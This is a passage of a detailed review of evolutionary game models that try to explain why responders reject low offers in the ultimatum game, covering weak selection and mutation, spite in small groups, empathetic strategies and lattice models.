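Strategies that demand more than they offer score 1 less, because players who use them reject one another's offers. When mutations are rare and *Nu* is close to zero, offering and demanding a third scores 0.83, compared with 0.50 for offering and demanding nothing. Selection favours the fairer pair, so the simplest form of the objection is wrong.

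Although the most common pair of offer and threshold includes a threshold of one third, the most common threshold overall is zero. Averaging the score over all possible offers gives (1 + *Nu*/2)(1/3 − *q*²), which falls as the threshold *q* rises from zero, whatever the mutation rate. A threshold of zero is compatible with every offer, whereas a threshold of one third does badly when paired with any lower offer.

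The same calculation for offers gives a peak at one half. As selection begins to act, it therefore lowers the average threshold from 0.5 but leaves the average offer unchanged. Rand and colleagues are right that selection can favour a fair strategy, but the average threshold in their model is this high because selection is too weak to lower it further.

### Where the mutants come from

Akdeniz and van Veelen trace much of the result to the way mutants arise. Random mutants have an average offer and threshold of 0.5, so once selection has brought a population's averages below that level, new mutants typically offer and demand more than existing players. Mutation then keeps pushing both averages up. To reduce this bias, they let each mutation change the parent's offer or threshold by at most 0.1 in either direction.

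Both averages dropped significantly. At *w* = 1 and *w* = 10, they stayed below human levels even when every newborn player mutated. At *w* = 0.1, they could reach those levels only with very high mutation rates. Rand and colleagues had also tried small mutations and reported that thresholds stayed above zero and offers stayed above thresholds. The two teams agree on that pattern but disagree about how much randomness it takes to reach human levels.

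Weak selection can also produce realistic averages with an unrealistic distribution of strategies. With *w* and *u* both at 0.001, Akdeniz and van Veelen found that nearly all players had the same strategy at any one time, while the population's average wandered almost all the way from 0 to 1. The average threshold was above the average offer almost half the time. In human populations, by contrast, individuals differ widely, populations differ much less, and offers are usually higher than thresholds. With frequent, unrestricted mutation, the averages were steady, but individual strategies were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1.

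Small mutations do not lower offers in every model. In Zhang (2013), *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game*, two players repeatedly play a game with two possible offers and make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. When the lower offer is small, the proposer has more to lose from a rejection than the responder, and learns to raise the offer before the responder learns to accept less. Offers end up between 40% and 50%. If mutations are rare, the long-term average offer is about 32% when mutants can have any strategy, and approaches 50% as mutations become smaller. But proposers in this model know what the responder accepted before. Zhang notes that if they don't know the responder's demand, learning leads to the self-interested outcome, so the model does not explain rejection between anonymous strangers.

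### Responders who make more mistakes than proposers

An earlier theory also relied on random error, but in learning. In *Learning to be imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) argued that responders are likely to be noisier than proposers, because they lose less when a low offer fails and so have less reason to learn carefully. They modelled proposers and responders as separate, very large populations whose members divide 40 units. Each population follows the replicator equation with mutation, at a rate that can differ between the two.

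Suppose almost every proposer offers 0.3. Responders then earn nearly the same with any threshold up to 0.3, so random experimentation spreads them across that range. If they are spread evenly, only two thirds of them accept an offer of 0.2, and a proposer who makes that offer earns 0.53 on average, compared with 0.70 for offering 0.3. Cutting the offer therefore lowers the proposer's earnings, and the same is true for any common offer up to one half. If proposers also experimented a lot, low offers would become common enough for responders to learn to accept them.

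Gale and colleagues conclude that noisy learning readily leads to Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect, so there is no special reason to predict the smallest offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen consider unequal error rates more plausible for learning than for genes. They also found that the model can have several stable outcomes even when the two rates are equal. With 50 possible offers and a mutation rate of 0.05, the most common offer could be 15%, 17% or 19% of the sum, depending on where the population started. As in the model of Rand and colleagues, high offers and thresholds depended heavily on mutants that could have any strategy. When mutations changed strategies only slightly, the mutation rate had to be much higher to produce the same averages.

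Random error around a purely selfish choice cannot explain why people reject some positive offers more often than they accept them. A selfish responder who makes random errors might accept an offer of nothing half the time, since it makes no difference to them, but should accept any positive offer more often than they reject it. Akdeniz and van Veelen tested this on 1,496 decisions from experiments in which responders replied to actual offers. In their fitted curve, the acceptance rate is about 26% for an offer of nothing and reaches 50% only at an offer of about 14%.

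Errors in choosing a threshold do not explain the data either. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that if rejection only reduces fitness, higher thresholds must be rarer than lower ones, however much noise there is. The thresholds they pooled from experiments do not show this decline, so they conclude that high thresholds must bring some benefit, such as the better offers that commitment can secure.

### When larger offers must be at least as acceptable

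The models so far give every responder a threshold, so a player who accepts 20% must also accept 30%. Tomlin (2015), in *Rational Constraints and the Evolution of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game*, tested how much the results depend on this assumption. Each simulated player had separate probabilities of making and accepting each of 11 offers, from nothing to the whole sum in steps of 10%. In one version, the acceptance probabilities evolved independently. In the other, players had to be at least as willing to accept a larger offer as a smaller one.

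After 500,000 generations, offers of 10% dominated when the probabilities were independent. With the constraint, the most common offer was 30% or 40%. In constrained populations of 100, more than half of all offers were 30%, and 30% remained the most common offer even when everyone started by offering and accepting 10%. Larger populations evolved somewhat lower offers in both versions.

The constraint makes even randomly chosen acceptance rates rise with the size of the offer. Without selection, the average rate increases by about 8 percentage points per step, from roughly 8% for an offer of nothing. A proposer facing such responders would earn about 0.15 by offering 10% and 0.25 by offering 40%. Proposers therefore soon stop making very low offers, and responders then have little to gain by becoming more willing to accept them. When the acceptance probabilities are independent, a random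 responder is as likely to accept 10% as 40%, so proposers do better with the smaller offer.

This fits Vanderschraaf's finding that the minimum offer wins more often when responders can use rules other than thresholds. Restricting responders to thresholds is reasonable, since few people who accept 20% would turn down 30%. But under that restriction, random mutation produces responders who are more likely to reject low offers than high ones, even before selection acts.

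### Is so much randomness plausible?

Schank and Miller object that modellers have not explained why selection should be so weak, or mutation so frequent, for behaviour as important to human survival as dividing resources. They illustrate how weak selection is with payoffs between 0 and 0.5. At *w* = 0.1, a player who earns 0.5 is only 5% more likely to reproduce than one who earns nothing. At *w* = 5, the same player is about twelve times as likely to reproduce, which they consider closer to selection in direct proportion to payoffs.

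Rand and colleagues had already given two reasons for weak selection. People take part in many kinds of interaction, so any one may contribute little to overall fitness, and people who learn from others often misjudge who is successful. The first reason conflicts with Schank and Miller's premise. The game's effect on fitness should be large if it represents sharing food and other essentials, but could be small if it represents an occasional bargain.

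The second reason can hold even if bargaining is important, as long as its results are hard to see. Schank and Miller reply to this kind of argument that imitation becomes a coin flip when it hardly depends on success, which raises the same problem. The error required is certainly large, because people would have to be almost unable to tell who is more successful. Rand and colleagues use *w* = 0.16 and *u* = 0.01 as a representative case, and at that intensity a player who earns 0.1 more per meeting is only 1.6% more likely to be copied.

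Akdeniz and van Veelen offer a partial defence of high mutation rates. If many genes each have a small effect on offers and thresholds, sexual reproduction can maintain a lot of variation with much less mutation. But this would make children resemble their parents, as small mutations do, so it cannot justify giving mutants completely random strategies. Schank and Miller raised the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.1 in their model of a population divided into groups. The averages remained close to the human ones, but players rejected over 27% of offers of half or more, compared with about 4% in experiments.

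## Rejection as a way to lower a rival's payoff

Rejection can survive without weak selection or frequent mutation if each player competes with only a few others. Selection favours players who do better than their competitors. A responder who rejects an offer *p* loses *p* while the proposer loses 1 − *p*, so the responder gains 1 − 2*p* relative to the proposer. This gain is positive whenever *p* is below one half.

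### Why the group has to be small

Most responders have more competitors than the one proposer they are facing. Suppose *N* players compete, including the responder. The proposer's loss of 1 − *p* lowers the average payoff of the other *N* − 1 players by (1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1). The responder gains on that average if

*p* < (1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1).

Multiplying both sides by *N* − 1 and adding *p* gives *Np* < 1, so rejection pays only if *p* is below 1/*N*.

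| Players who compete (*N*) | Rejection pays for offers below | Responder's loss from rejecting 0.1 | Average loss of the others | Responder's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.009 | −0.091 |

In the group of 100, the responder gains on the proposer by rejecting but falls behind the other 98 players, who lose nothing. Nowak and colleagues mention the same limit and conclude that the argument works only for very small groups. The average human threshold of about 0.27 is above 1/*N* in any group of four or more. Relative payoff alone could therefore explain that threshold only if people competed in groups of two or three. Competition can be that local in some models, for example between neighbours on a lattice.

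### A taste for revenge

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, derived this limit in a model where preferences evolve and players act rationally on them. Proposers can offer half or a fixed low amount. Selfish players care only about their own money, while vengeful players also enjoy rejecting low offers. Fitness depends only on material payoffs, not on this enjoyment. Proposers know how many players in the population are vengeful, but not which ones.

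Suppose a group of five has one vengeful member and four selfish ones. Everyone offers 0.1, and each pair plays once in each role. The vengeful player keeps 0.9 from each of its four proposals and rejects all four offers it receives, for a total of 3.6. Each selfish player keeps 0.9 from three proposals and accepts four offers of 0.1, for a total of 3.1. Everyone would have earned 4 without the rejections, but the vengeful player now earns more than the others, so its strategy spreads.

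As vengeful players spread, low offers become riskier. If the low offer is 0.1, a proposer does at least as well by offering half once about 44% of possible responders are vengeful. Proposers of both types then switch to even splits, everyone earns the same, and selection stops. If the vengeful share later drifts down far enough for low offers to return, vengeful players earn more again and recover. In a large population, by contrast, lenient players do better than strict ones whenever anyone makes a low offer.

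Huck and Oechssler extended the result to a large population divided into groups that split when they reach a maximum size. If the low offer is below one divided by the maximum group size, players almost always make fair offers in the long run as mutation becomes very rare, regardless of the total population size. But payoffs are compared across the whole population, and the vengeful player in the example earns 3.6 while members of a peaceful group of five earn 4. Rejecting a low offer helps a player relative to its own group but hurts it relative to other groups, so the vengeful type may have to survive a period in which its group does worse than others.

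The result also depends on letting proposers adjust. When Huck and Oechssler gave players fixed strategies instead of preferences, low offers won, because a fair population could again drift towards leniency. Returning to fair offers took two mutations, one that made players reject low offers and another that made someone offer half. Rational proposers don't need the second mutation, because they raise their offers as soon as they know rejections have become likely. Huck and Oechssler admit that it is demanding to assume proposers know their group's make-up. They attribute the even splits entirely to justified fear of rejection, since nobody in the model wants to treat others fairly.

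### Fairness through spite

Biologists call an act that costs the actor altruistic if it benefits someone else and spiteful if it harms someone else. Rejecting an offer leaves both players poorer, so within a single game it is spiteful. In a small group, rejection can spread because it harms a competitor, even if it benefits no one else.

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, studied this possibility with the four strategies of the two-offer game. Low proposers keep 0.9 and fair ones offer half. They found that the spiteful strategy, which makes low offers but rejects them, can spread under negative assortment, where players meet types other than their own more often than chance would predict. In their model, a player meets someone with a different strategy with probability *r*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

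Spite spreads when *r* is greater than the payoff the spiteful player gives up divided by the payoff the rival loses. If a responder rejects an offer of 0.1, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9, so spiteful players can invade a self-interested population once *r* exceeds 1/9. Small populations have some negative assortment because players never meet themselves. Forber and Smead put this effect at 1/(*N* − 1). Substituting it into their condition for an offer *p* gives *p*/(1 − *p*) < 1/(*N* − 1), which simplifies to the same 1/*N* rule, *p* < 1/*N*.

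They ran 10,000 simulations from random starting populations at each level of assortment, without mutation:

| Outcome | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.10 | *r* = 0.15 | *r* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-interested | 71% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Lenient and strict players, all offering half | 29% | 27% | 27% | 24% |
| Spiteful and lenient players together | 0% | 14% | 73% | 76% |
| Average share of fair offers | 29% | 34% | 61% | 44% |

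Spite makes fair offers more common because an even split is the only offer a spiteful player gains nothing by rejecting, since the responder would lose as much as the proposer. Too much negative assortment weakens this effect because spiteful players then displace those who offer half. With a little mutation, the mixture of lenient and strict players disappears, and only spite maintains a substantial share of fair offers. That share rises from 0.1% at *r* = 0 to 47% at *r* = 0.15.

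Positive assortment, in which players meet their own type more often, made almost no difference here, although it normally helps altruism to evolve. Between 71% and 73% of populations still became self-interested.

The mixture of spiteful and lenient players doesn't look much like a fair society. At *r* = 0.15, Forber and Smead's formula gives 54% spiteful players and 46% lenient ones. Spiteful players make all the low offers and reject them from one another, so about a quarter of all offers fail, compared with 16% in experiments. Lenient players offer half and never reject anything. Forber and Smead hesitate to call these rejections punishment, because low offers are common and nobody is enforcing an expectation of fairness. They accept the term for the mixture of lenient and strict players, where the threat of rejection keeps offers high.

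### Adding strategies one at a time

Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, separated the effects of altruism and spite by starting with a self-interested strategy and a fair one, then adding five others in turn. Their proposers can offer 0.01, 0.50 or 0.51. The ordinary fair strategy offers half and rejects only 0.01. The last strategy they added also offers half but rejects both 0.01 and 0.51. Some experiments outside student populations have found such non-monotonic rejection, in which people refuse offers that are too high as well as too low.

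The table gives the payoffs of three strategies against each opponent, in the order in which the opponents enter.

| Opponent | Self-interested | Fair, rejects 0.01 | Fair, rejects 0.01 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fair, rejects 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Altruist who offers 0.50 | 1.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Spiteful, rejects 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Altruist who offers 0.51 | 1.50 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
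| Spiteful, rejects 0.01 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fair, rejects 0.01 and 0.51 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5.01 | 5.51 | 5.00 |

Selection is very weak in this model, so all strategies remain about equally common and the totals show fairly well which ones do better. The first two strategies start with equal totals. Each altruist then gives the self-interested strategy a 0.49 lead, because it can offer altruists almost nothing and still receive half or more from them. Each spiteful strategy cancels that lead by rejecting the self-interested player's low offers. Zhang and Fu conclude that altruism inhibits fairness and spite promotes it. The spiteful strategies don't have to do well themselves, since mutation keeps supplying them.

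Fairness takes its first overall lead when the last strategy is added, which Zhang and Fu attribute to non-monotonic rejection, but their own payoffs make this doubtful. They measure fairness by averaging the two fair strategies, and the newcomer, which also refuses 0.51, scores slightly less than the self-interested strategy. The ordinary fair strategy is ahead because the newcomer offers half and rejects 0.01. Refusing 0.51 only costs the newcomer money when it meets a generous altruist. If a second copy of the ordinary fair strategy had entered instead, the fair average would have been 5.51 rather than about 5.26. The model supports the claim about spite better than the claim about refusing generous offers.

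### The case for calling it altruistic

Rejecting an offer makes both players poorer, but it may still help others. A proposer who loses money on a low offer may offer more to the next responder, who benefits without having had to reject anything. Punishers then bear the cost of enforcing a norm that benefits everyone, as the strict players did in the two-offer game.

The best evidence for such benefits comes from public goods experiments, in which group members decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Fehr and Henrich report that contributions typically collapse unless members can punish those who give too little. With punishment available, people who met only once contributed 60 to 70% of their money, and members of lasting groups contributed 95%. They also use this difference to answer the objection that people punish strangers because they mistake them for long-term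 partners. Subjects notice whether they will meet again, and many punish even when they won't.

This is strong evidence that punishment can help a group, but punishing a free-rider in the public goods game protects a fund that everyone uses, while rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game destroys the sum being divided. The wider benefit of a rejection depends on whether the proposer, or someone who hears about it, behaves better afterwards.

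### Do people who reject low offers also help others?

Strong reciprocity involves both rewarding kindness and punishing unfairness. If both come from one preference for fairness, people who reject low offers should also be unusually willing to cooperate and return favours. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* by having the same people play several games. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse. In the trust game, one player entrusts money to another, who can return some of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate at some personal cost.

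Willingness to reject low offers was not correlated with generosity, cooperation or returning money in these games. Subjects' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they rejected low offers to avoid accepting an inferior position. These results are a reason not to treat a rejection as evidence that someone is a strong reciprocator. But they don't show that strong reciprocators are rare, because there could also be no correlation if some rejecters are generous and others are not.

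Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, found that both fair and spiteful people reject low offers. In two large experiments, they compared people's rejections with their behaviour as dictators, who have complete control over how the money is divided. Some of those who rejected low offers divided the money fairly, while others kept more for themselves. Two people can therefore have the same rejection threshold even if one wants fairness for everyone and the other dislikes being behind.

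There is also little support for calling rejection "altruistic" in a study of unusually altruistic people. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that adults with a record of extraordinary altruism rejected unfair offers no more often than a control group. People who rated themselves as more altruistic did punish more, but the extraordinary altruists had not rated themselves higher than the controls. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues prefer the term "costly punishment", which assumes no motive.

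Spite, a wish to reduce the proposer's payoff, doesn't explain every rejection either. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps the rest. Rejection therefore doesn't punish the proposer, and it widens the gap between them. *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (2009) reports that people often reject low offers anyway. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) describes an earlier experiment by Yamagishi's group in which some people did so even when they couldn't communicate with the proposer. Anger or pride could explain these rejections.

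### Motive and evolutionary effect

These experiments examine whether people reject offers to uphold fairness, hurt a rival, protect their pride or express anger, while the models examine who gains and loses when the habit spreads. Someone may reject an offer out of fairness even if the habit evolved because it held back competitors, and a spiteful person who rejects low offers may teach proposers to be more generous to everybody else. Yamagishi and colleagues' results therefore challenge strong reciprocity as a description of what people want, but they cannot show whether rejection benefits a group.

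The models also leave motive open. Huck and Oechssler's vengeful players enjoy rejecting low offers, and they spread because rejection hurts their rivals more than it hurts them, while Forber and Smead's spiteful players have no feelings. "Altruistic" reasonably describes the effect of rejection when rejecters suffer a lasting loss and others receive better offers as a result. It is misleading when rejecters spread because they gain on their competitors, even if the population ends up with high thresholds either way.

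## When a player's offer is tied to his or her own threshold

Some models produce even splits without reputation, weak selection or rivalry within a small group. In these models, each player has one number, which is both the share they offer and the smallest share they would accept (*p* = *q*). Modellers call such players empathetic, and *A brief review on evolutionary game models for the emergence of fairness* (2025) still lists empathy among the main mechanisms behind fairness.

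Page and Nowak use "empathy" to mean a way of predicting what a stranger will do, not a feeling. A proposer who would accept 0.3 assumes that the responder would too, and therefore offers 0.3.

### What the assumption rules out

In the two-offer game, punishment collapsed because lenient players could free-ride on strict ones. If *p* = *q*, nobody can combine a high offer with a low threshold. Anyone who accepts 0.1 must also offer 0.1, and strict players reject that. The spiteful strategy, which offers 0.1 but rejects it, is also impossible.

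Tying the offer to the threshold leaves only self-interested and strict players. Strict players still win if they start as more than 40% of the population, and there are no longer free-riders to slowly replace them.

### The climb to one half

Sinatra and colleagues worked out what happens in a large well-mixed population that starts with strategies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a player with the number *x* meets an opponent with the number *y*. If *y* is smaller, the opponent accepts *x* but the player rejects *y*, so the player earns 1 − *x*. If *y* is larger, only the opponent's offer goes through, and the player earns *y*. Since a share *x* of opponents have a smaller number, the player's average payoff is

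*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*²)/2 = 1/2 + *x* − 3*x*²/2.

Two players with different numbers always complete exactly one of their two deals. They share a total of 1, so the population average is 1/2. The player's lead over the average is therefore

*x* − 3*x*²/2,

which is largest at *x* = 1/3. It is negative above 2/3, so the highest offers die out first. This initially lowers the average offer, even though the population later becomes fair.

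Once the high offers are gone, the player with the larger number earns more in each pairing. If players with 0.4 and 0.3 meet, only the offer of 0.4 is accepted, and the player who made it keeps 0.6. Above one half, the player with the smaller number earns more, because a player who offers 0.7 keeps only 0.3. Sinatra and colleagues therefore expect the population to converge on one half.

The climb is gradual because a strategy can win a pairing without earning the most against everyone. If the remaining strategies are spread evenly between some lowest value *a* and one half, the strategy (1 + *a*)/3 earns the most. This value rises as selection removes the lowest offers, from 0.33 when *a* is 0 to 0.40 when *a* is 0.2 and 0.47 when *a* is 0.4.

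Page and Nowak reached the same endpoint with their version of adaptive dynamics, in which strategies fill a narrow band of width ε around the average. With a single number *p*, a player's payoff changes at the rate

(1 − 2*p*)/ε − 1/2.

For *p* = 0.3 and ε = 0.02, the rate is 19.5. This is the sum of the full game's rates at the same values, which were 34.5 for the offer and −15 for the threshold. Selection still favors a lower threshold, but it favors a higher offer more strongly, so the two rise together. The rate reaches zero at *p* = 1/2 − ε/4, which is 0.495 here.

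In Page and Nowak's simulation of 100 players, the average also settled close to one half when *p* and *q* were equal, whereas it fell close to zero in the full game.

The climb also needs some variation between players. If everyone has exactly 0.3, each player earns 1 per meeting, while a mutant with 0.4 earns only 0.6. Mutants also earn less than the others at any other shared value, so a perfectly uniform population does not change. If players' values differ slightly around 0.3, they complete only one deal per meeting with each other and earn about 0.5 on average, which is less than the mutant's 0.6.

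In this variation, two players with different numbers complete only one of their two deals, so half of all offers fail even when everyone's number is close to one half, whereas human responders reject about 16% of offers.

### Wanting the same amount in either role

Sinatra and colleagues also studied players they called pragmatic, who want the same amount whether they propose or respond. A pragmatic player who offers 0.3 keeps 0.7 as proposer and demands 0.7 as responder, so *p* = 1 − *q*. Two such players complete both deals if their offers add up to at least 1, and neither deal otherwise.

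From evenly spread offers, a player who offers *x* finds a willing partner with probability *x* and earns 2*x* − 3*x*²/2 on average. The population average is again 1/2, which gives a lead of

−3*x*²/2 + 2*x* − 1/2.

This curve is the mirror image of the one for empathetic players, with its peak at 2/3 instead of 1/3.

| Offer | Lead over the average if *p* = *q* | Lead over the average if *p* = 1 − *q* |
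|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0 |

Low offers now disappear first. Once every offer is at least one half, all deals go through, and a player's lead is the average offer minus his or her own. Selection then favours smaller offers until they reach one half, and they cannot settle lower because two players who both offer less than half never reach a deal.

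The pragmatic setting is a weak test of whether fairness can beat self-interest, because a player who offers nothing must demand everything, which rules out the self-interested strategy. Empathetic players can offer nothing and accept anything, so a population of them could in principle become self-interested. In simulations on random and scale-free networks, Sinatra and colleagues again found that offers peaked near one half in both settings, with a wider spread on scale-free networks.

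### When only some players are empathetic

Page and Nowak reported that fairness evolves even if only a small fraction of players offer their own threshold. Zhang, Liu and Li (2019) write in *Effects of empathy on the evolution of fairness in group-structured populations* that, in follow-up work, a small proportion of such empathetic players was enough for fairness to evolve in an unstructured population, but selection did not favour empathy when the proportion itself could evolve.

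A rough calculation shows how a minority of responders can keep everyone's offers high. A proposer who cuts an offer from 0.40 to 0.39 gains 0.01 from each responder who accepts and loses 0.60 from each who refuses, so the cut is profitable only if fewer than about 1.6% refuse. Empathetic players cannot lower their thresholds without also lowering their offers, which others may then reject. But a player whose offer is not tied to the threshold can keep making the high offer while accepting less, as lenient players do, so it is not surprising that empathy fails to spread by itself.

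Zhang and colleagues varied the empathetic share from 0 to 1 in a population of 50 players divided into nine groups. Players interacted only within their group, and one newborn in ten moved to another group. When 10% of newborns were mutants, a larger empathetic share brought average offers and thresholds closer to one half. When 40% were mutants, it raised the average threshold but lowered the average offer.

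With so many mutants, the averages depend heavily on which new strategies can appear. Independent mutants include players who make high offers and accept low ones, and these players do well because most of their deals go through. Empathetic mutants cannot do both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that empathy inhibits fairness when mutation is frequent. This conclusion fits offers better than punishment, because a larger empathetic share raised thresholds at all but the very highest mutation rates, where it made little difference.

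Even in a fully empathetic population, the average offer does not always stay at one half. Under strong selection, Zhang and colleagues found the lowest average offer at an intermediate mutation rate. Random mutants keep returning the population to the early stage, in which selection favours offers near one third. If nearly every newborn is a mutant, the average offer returns to one half, which is the average among mutants.

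### Exact copies on a lattice

Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011), in *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited*, placed empathetic players on a 40 × 40 square lattice, where each played with four neighbours. In some versions, players copied their best-paid neighbour, and in others they followed Sinatra and colleagues' rule, which compares a player with one random neighbour. Players either took each role once per meeting or received their roles at random. Copying was either exact or included an error of up to 0.001 in either direction.

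The table gives the average final offer over 10,000 runs.

| Whom players copy | Roles | Exact copying | Copying with small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-paid neighbour | each role once | 0.323 | 0.500 |
| Best-paid neighbour | random | 0.405 | 0.500 |
| Random neighbour who earned more | each role once | 0.482 | 0.500 |
| Random neighbour who earned more | random | 0.482 | 0.500 |

Without randomness, different offers coexisted in stable clusters. Suppose a block of nine players with 0.4 sits among players with 0.3. A player surrounded by exact copies earns 4, one in the middle of the block's edge earns 3.6, and one just outside it earns 3.4. Players on both sides of the boundary earn less than 4, but each has a better-paid neighbour of the same type. Players who copy their best-paid neighbour therefore keep their strategy, and the block neither grows nor shrinks. The lattice freezes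 early, while offers near one third are still the most successful, so the average ends up at 0.323.

A copying error of at most 0.001 breaks this deadlock because players of the same type no longer match exactly. When they meet, they complete one deal instead of two and earn about 0.5 each on average. A single player who offers 0.4 among players who offer about 0.3 earns 2.4 from four neighbours, while those neighbours earn about 1.9 each. The neighbours copy the more generous player, so the higher offer spreads.

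Randomness in roles or in the choice of neighbour also ended coexistence, but without errors the final offer stayed below one half. Iranzo and colleagues attribute this to the early success of offers near one third, which often eliminates players close to one half. Exact copying cannot bring their strategies back. The loss was greater on a small lattice of ten players per side, where the final offer was 0.435 instead of 0.482. When players copied their best-paid neighbour and roles were random, some runs on the large lattice ended with everyone making very low offers.

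### One strategy that is free of the tie

All players in these lattice models are empathetic. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game*, added one strategy whose offer *p* and threshold *q* could each take any value. They sorted empathetic players into five types, each covering a fifth of the range from 0 to 1, with the fair type between 0.4 and 0.6. A player who copied an empathetic type received a new random value within that type's range, while the added strategy's *p* and *q* stayed fixed.

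Without the outsider, the fair type took over the lattice. It also won if the outsider demanded more than it offered, or offered more than 0.82, because the outsider then died out. For other combinations of the outsider's offer and demand, the fair type never took over the whole lattice. Depending on those two values, the outsider could win outright, leave a less generous empathetic type in control, or coexist with one or two types.

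Some of the mixtures never stopped changing. With an outsider that offered 0.02 and accepted anything, Szolnoki and colleagues saw travelling fronts and rotating spirals. Players with values between 0.2 and 0.4 displaced those below 0.2, who displaced the outsiders, who displaced the players between 0.2 and 0.4. When the outsider offered 0.645 and accepted anything, one member of the cycle was an alliance of outsiders and fair players. Together they could invade an area of fair players only, but players between 0.2 and 0.4 could then invade the alliance.

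The outsider often helped another type survive, and that type then kept fair players from taking over. An outsider with an offer of 0.81 and a threshold of 0.536 even allowed players who offered between 0.6 and 0.8 to persist. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that fairness through empathy is "rather vulnerable" to a strategy outside the *p* = *q* rule.

Outsiders do well partly because they offer more than their own threshold. Two outsiders who each offer 0.4 and accept 0.3 complete both deals and earn 1 each, whereas two empathetic players with slightly different values complete only one deal and earn 0.5 on average. Tying offers to thresholds therefore protects punishment from free-riders but also makes the players who follow this rule lose deals with each other.

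### How many offers players can choose from

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, then dropped the tie completely. They divided offers and thresholds into *N* equal intervals each, giving *N* × *N* strategies for players on a square lattice. With *N* = 3 or 5, two strategies survived together. Both had thresholds in the lowest interval, but one had offers in that interval too, while the other had offers one interval higher.

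With more intervals, a single strategy took over, and its offer was usually one interval above its threshold. The table gives the midpoints of the most frequent winners.

| Number of intervals (*N*) | Winning offer | Winning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 161 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Offers and thresholds ended up close together for every *N* above 5, but they approached one half only when players had many choices. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that fairness depends heavily on the number of choices and empathy much less so. Their results stayed the same when they replaced a tenth of the lattice's links with random ones.

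The number of choices seems to matter more than copying errors, although the paper's title credits accurate imitation. In the main simulations, players who copied a strategy received random values within its intervals. Szolnoki and colleagues also ran a version without this randomness and got the same main results. People who bargain in whole coins have few possible offers, so the coarse versions are not obviously less realistic than the fine ones.

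### Does the assumption build in the conclusion?

The main objection to *p* = *q* is that it assumes much of what a theory of punishment should explain. It stops players from lowering their thresholds while still making good offers, which is how punishment dies out in the full game. It also means that anything that favours generous offers produces high thresholds, even if rejection never benefits the responder. In Page and Nowak's paired simulations, removing the tie was enough to turn a fair population into a self-interested one.

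Tying offers to thresholds also describes human subjects poorly, since on average they offer clearly more than the minimum they would accept. People may well use their own preferences to guess what a stranger will accept, but they can still add a margin in case the guess is wrong.

Iranzo, Floría and colleagues (2012), in *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game*, accept that earlier models imposed empathy from outside, but argue that selection can bring *p* and *q* close together by itself when players meet only a few others at a time and roles vary at random. This answers part of the objection, because modellers no longer have to forbid lenient strategies. In large well-mixed populations, however, offers and thresholds that can evolve separately still fall close to zero. A small gap between the two numbers also does not guarantee an even split, since a population that offers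 0.32 and accepts as little as 0.30 is nearly empathetic too.

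## Few fixed neighbours: lattices, clustering and the number of contacts

Independent offers and thresholds need not fall to zero when players have fixed places and deal only with their neighbours. Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000), in *The spatial ultimatum game*, found that much fairer strategies evolve in this setting than in a well-mixed population. Killingback and Studer (2001), in *Spatial Ultimatum Games, collaborations and the evolution of fairness*, found a similar effect when they extended the game to joint tasks such as hunting. Several individuals can often do such tasks more efficiently than one.

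### How a stricter strategy spreads along a ring

The simplest network is a ring on which each player has two neighbours. After every round, a newcomer replaces each player and inherits the strategy of that player or one of the two neighbours, with probability proportional to the payoff the strategy earned. The inherited strategy then mutates slightly. *Evolutionary dynamics of the ultimatum game* (Wedgwood, 2010), a dissertation that Page supervised, sets out when a more demanding strategy is likely to spread under this rule.

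Suppose the residents make low offers, while a few mutants offer a higher share *p* and reject the residents' offers. When the two types meet, only the mutant's offer is accepted, so the mutant keeps 1 − *p* and the resident receives *p*. Two players of the same type earn 1 each.

When *p* = 0.4 and a long row of mutants borders a long row of residents, players away from the border earn 2. The last mutant earns 1 from the mutant behind it and 0.6 from the resident in front, for a total of 1.6, and the first resident earns 1.4. The last mutant's place therefore stays with the mutants with probability (2 + 1.6)/5 = 0.72, and the first resident's place passes to them with probability 1.6/5 = 0.32. The expected number of mutants in these two places rises from 1 to 1.04, so the row of mutants tends to grow. For any *p*, the expected number is (6 − 2*p*)/5, which is above 1 when *p* is below one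 half.

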